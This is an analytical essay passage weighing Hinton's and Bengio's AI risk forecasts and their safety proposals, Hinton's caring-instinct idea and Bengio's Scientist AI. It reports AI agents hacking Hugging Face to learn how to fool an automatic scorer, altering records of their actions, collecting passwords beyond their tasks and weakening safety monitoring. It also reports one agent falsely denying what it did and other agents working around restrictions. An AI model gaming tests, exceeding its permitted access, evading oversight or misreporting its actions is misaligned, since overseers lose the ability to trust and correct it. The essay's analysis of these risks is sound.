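The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to cheat on a test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved, some of which may have been impossible. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they reasoned that the automatic scorer might detect this. Through the attack, they hoped to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. They also altered records of what they had done. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack did not raise their scores.

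This differs a little from Hinton's account, in which the agents deceived human researchers. METR and Redwood found that the agents were mostly trying to deceive the scorer, though the altered records could have misled people too.

LeCun's claim that the agents did exactly what they were asked to do also fits the evidence poorly. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, and carried on. OpenAI found that some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. This is better evidence for Hinton's subgoal argument than the break-in, because nobody had asked the agents to collect these.

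OpenAI's own training had made this behaviour more likely. One training run rewarded agents for searching for hidden files and probing the limits of their tools, and they did so increasingly often. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports this. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues had warned in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) that rewards usually fail to capture everything developers want. OpenAI also taught its models to reason by rewarding success, so the method is difficult to give up.

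In late September OpenAI disclosed more break-ins besides the July attack, some of which took place after it had added safeguards, Ma reported. In October ABC News reported two cases in which OpenAI's agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent had then falsely denied doing so. The same month, Anthropic wrote in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

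These reports show that the problem affects more than one company, but not how common it is, because the companies find only the incidents they look for and may count them differently.

### Why it fell short of catastrophe

OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot". Bengio called that summer's incidents "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control" in *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026). A few days later he went further, saying humanity was "losing control" of AI, according to *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (The Korea Times, 2026).

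"Preview" is the more accurate word. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines loss of control as a situation with "no clear path to regaining control", and OpenAI had such a path. It deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted access to it, according to an update it published that month (OpenAI, 2026).

The same document lists abilities an AI system could use to undermine human control. The July agents clearly had some of them, including planning, evading oversight and carrying out cyberattacks. The list also includes persuading people and earning money, which the agents did not need for this attack.

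When people proposed simply switching off a dangerous AI, Hinton usually answered that it would talk them out of it. In July, the difficulty was noticing what the agents were doing. OpenAI could stop them once it understood, but it took about a week to find out that they had broken into Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who dealt with a security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant. Their repairs happened to wipe out the agents' message board, but the agents had built another by 8 July.

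Even a permanent loss of control might not be catastrophic. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares it to computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. The comparison is useful, but unlike an ordinary virus, the July agents looked for a new method when somebody blocked the old one.

Bengio also seems to have been wrong about which threat would come first. In 2023 he expected misuse to become a serious threat first, with loss of control following some years later. The attack that most alarmed governments in 2026 began during a company's tests of its own models, and no human had directed the agents to carry it out.

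Several of the worst possibilities had not occurred by December 2026. No known epidemic had come from a pathogen designed with AI, a danger Bengio had warned the Senate about. In November, Hinton still described attacks on the financial system and the power supply as future risks. This doesn't refute the two men, who had mostly not said when such things would happen, but anyone who heard them in 2023 and expected a disaster within three years would have been wrong.

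### What would decide the 5 to 20 years

The range of 5 to 20 years runs from 2028 to 2043, so human-level AI in 2027 would count against it as much as human-level AI in 2050. Hinton gave the range "without much confidence", while Bengio gave it with 90% confidence in August 2023.

Such a wide range is hard to refute early. Suppose Bengio had spread his 90% evenly over the 15 years, at 6% a year, and put 5% on an earlier date and 5% on a later one. If human-level AI has not arrived by 2033, he has used up 35% of the total, and the chance that it will come after 2043 rises only from 5% to

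5 / (100 − 35) = 7.7%.

By 2040 it would still be only 22%. A few quiet years are therefore little evidence for or against his view.

In the meantime, the kind of progress AI makes is more informative. The forecast would look better if AI systems could take over ordinary office jobs for months at a time, learn them as a new employee does and notice their own mistakes. It would look worse if AI kept improving at mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers, but stalled at work that nobody can check quickly. People also need to agree on a test beforehand, or they will disagree about whether human-level AI has arrived.

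Hinton has changed his own forecast more than once. In his Romanes Lecture at Oxford in early 2024, he gave a 50% chance that AI would be smarter than people within 20 years. This was a more cautious forecast, since it left an even chance that AI would take longer, although Analytics India Magazine linked it to faster progress. In 2025 he told CBS that AI had developed faster than he expected and that human-level AI could arrive in ten years or less, Fortune reported. He found the progress of AI agents particularly frightening.

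### Hinton's caring machines

In 2023 Hinton told CBS that he could not see "a path that guarantees safety". CNN reported that he proposed a possible path at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, which was to give AI something like a mother's instinct to care for her child.

The idea goes back to 2015, when he named a baby's control over its mother as an exception to the rule that less intelligent things do not control more intelligent ones. Now he wanted engineers to reproduce that relationship between people and AI. He thought that trying to keep a superintelligent AI submissive would fail, because it would find ways around any restriction. He argued that an AI that cared about people would have no reason to look for ways around restrictions.

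Hinton also answered the worry that a superintelligent AI could rewrite itself to remove the instinct. He argued that a mother who could switch off her concern for her baby would not want to, because she does not want the baby harmed. This is a good argument, but it applies to any goal. An AI that cared about people in a slightly wrong way would have the same reason to keep its mistake and resist correction.

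The main objection is that nobody knows how to build such an instinct, as Hinton admitted. Maternal care evolved over millions of years and still sometimes fails. Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour they can measure, so an AI might learn to appear caring because that earns the reward.

People also might not like the result, since a good mother often overrules her child. Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with Hinton's approach and told CNN that AI should preserve people's dignity and agency. LeCun was more favorable and called the proposal a simplified version of his own plan to build objectives and guardrails into AI. Their reactions differed partly because the proposal has so little detail.

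Hinton remains worried despite the proposal. He had no regrets in 2023, but TechRadar reported that in November 2026 he said people might have been "better off never developing" AI, though he thought there was still time. He also feared that governments would regulate AI properly only after a serious incident.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio has a much more detailed plan, which is to build a very capable AI that understands the world but does not act in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this "Scientist AI" and describes it as non-agentic, meaning that it has no goals of its own.

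It would combine a world model, which proposes theories to explain the available data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio and Hu had recommended a design close to this in March 2023 as a way to make AI reason better, and Bengio now pursues that research to make AI safe.

The system is meant to consider several theories at once instead of trusting the likeliest one. If T₁, T₂ and so on are the theories, the probability that an action will do harm is

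P(harm) = P(T₁) × P(harm if T₁) + P(T₂) × P(harm if T₂) + …

Suppose an AI agent is about to delete some old company files. Scientist AI estimates a 90% chance that the files are duplicates, in which case the risk of harm is 0.5%, and a 10% chance that they are the only copies, in which case the risk is 80%. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 80%, or about 8.5%. If the company accepts at most 1%, Scientist AI should block the deletion, but a system that considered only the most likely theory, that the files are duplicates, would allow it.

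Bengio and his co-authors want to use Scientist AI as such a guardrail on other AI systems, and also to help scientists and to do safety research on still more capable AI. They recognize that the system might develop goals. If it predicts elections, for example, it could influence voters and so make its predictions come true. They therefore suggest asking it what would happen in a world where it did not exist or had no effect. They also argue that more computing power should make Scientist AI safer, because its training has a single correct solution that a larger system can approach more closely. If they are right, this would be a great advantage over present methods.

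The main objection is that companies want agents. A system that only answers questions cannot book a flight or run a factory, and anyone can turn it into an agent by attaching it to a program that carries out its answers, as Bengio recognised in 2023. If it is used as a guardrail for agents, it has to judge plans made by systems that may be as clever as it is. An agent could also search for harmful actions that the guardrail wrongly rates as safe, much as the July agents studied the scorer they were trying to fool. Bengio and colleagues discuss defences against such attacks, but their paper is a research plan, and its claim of safety by design still needs testing on a very capable system.

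Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in 2025 to carry out this work. In September 2026 the governments of Canada and Germany gave it 300 million Canadian dollars (about 216 million US dollars). That is a lot for a non-profit, but much less than the cost of the billion-dollar supercomputers that, according to the 2023 position paper, produced the most powerful AI systems. Bengio wrote in his October letter that LawZero had a plan to secure billions more.

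In the same letter he wrote that he had "never been more confident" that he and others were on course to build AI that people can control. Three years earlier he had concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. His new confidence deserves some caution, because he was recruiting researchers for organisations like his own and had no finished system to show them. Three weeks before the letter, he had complained that humanity was losing control. The two views are compatible, because he now believes that a safe design is possible but told the researchers that LawZero and similar groups lack the time and the people to finish one.
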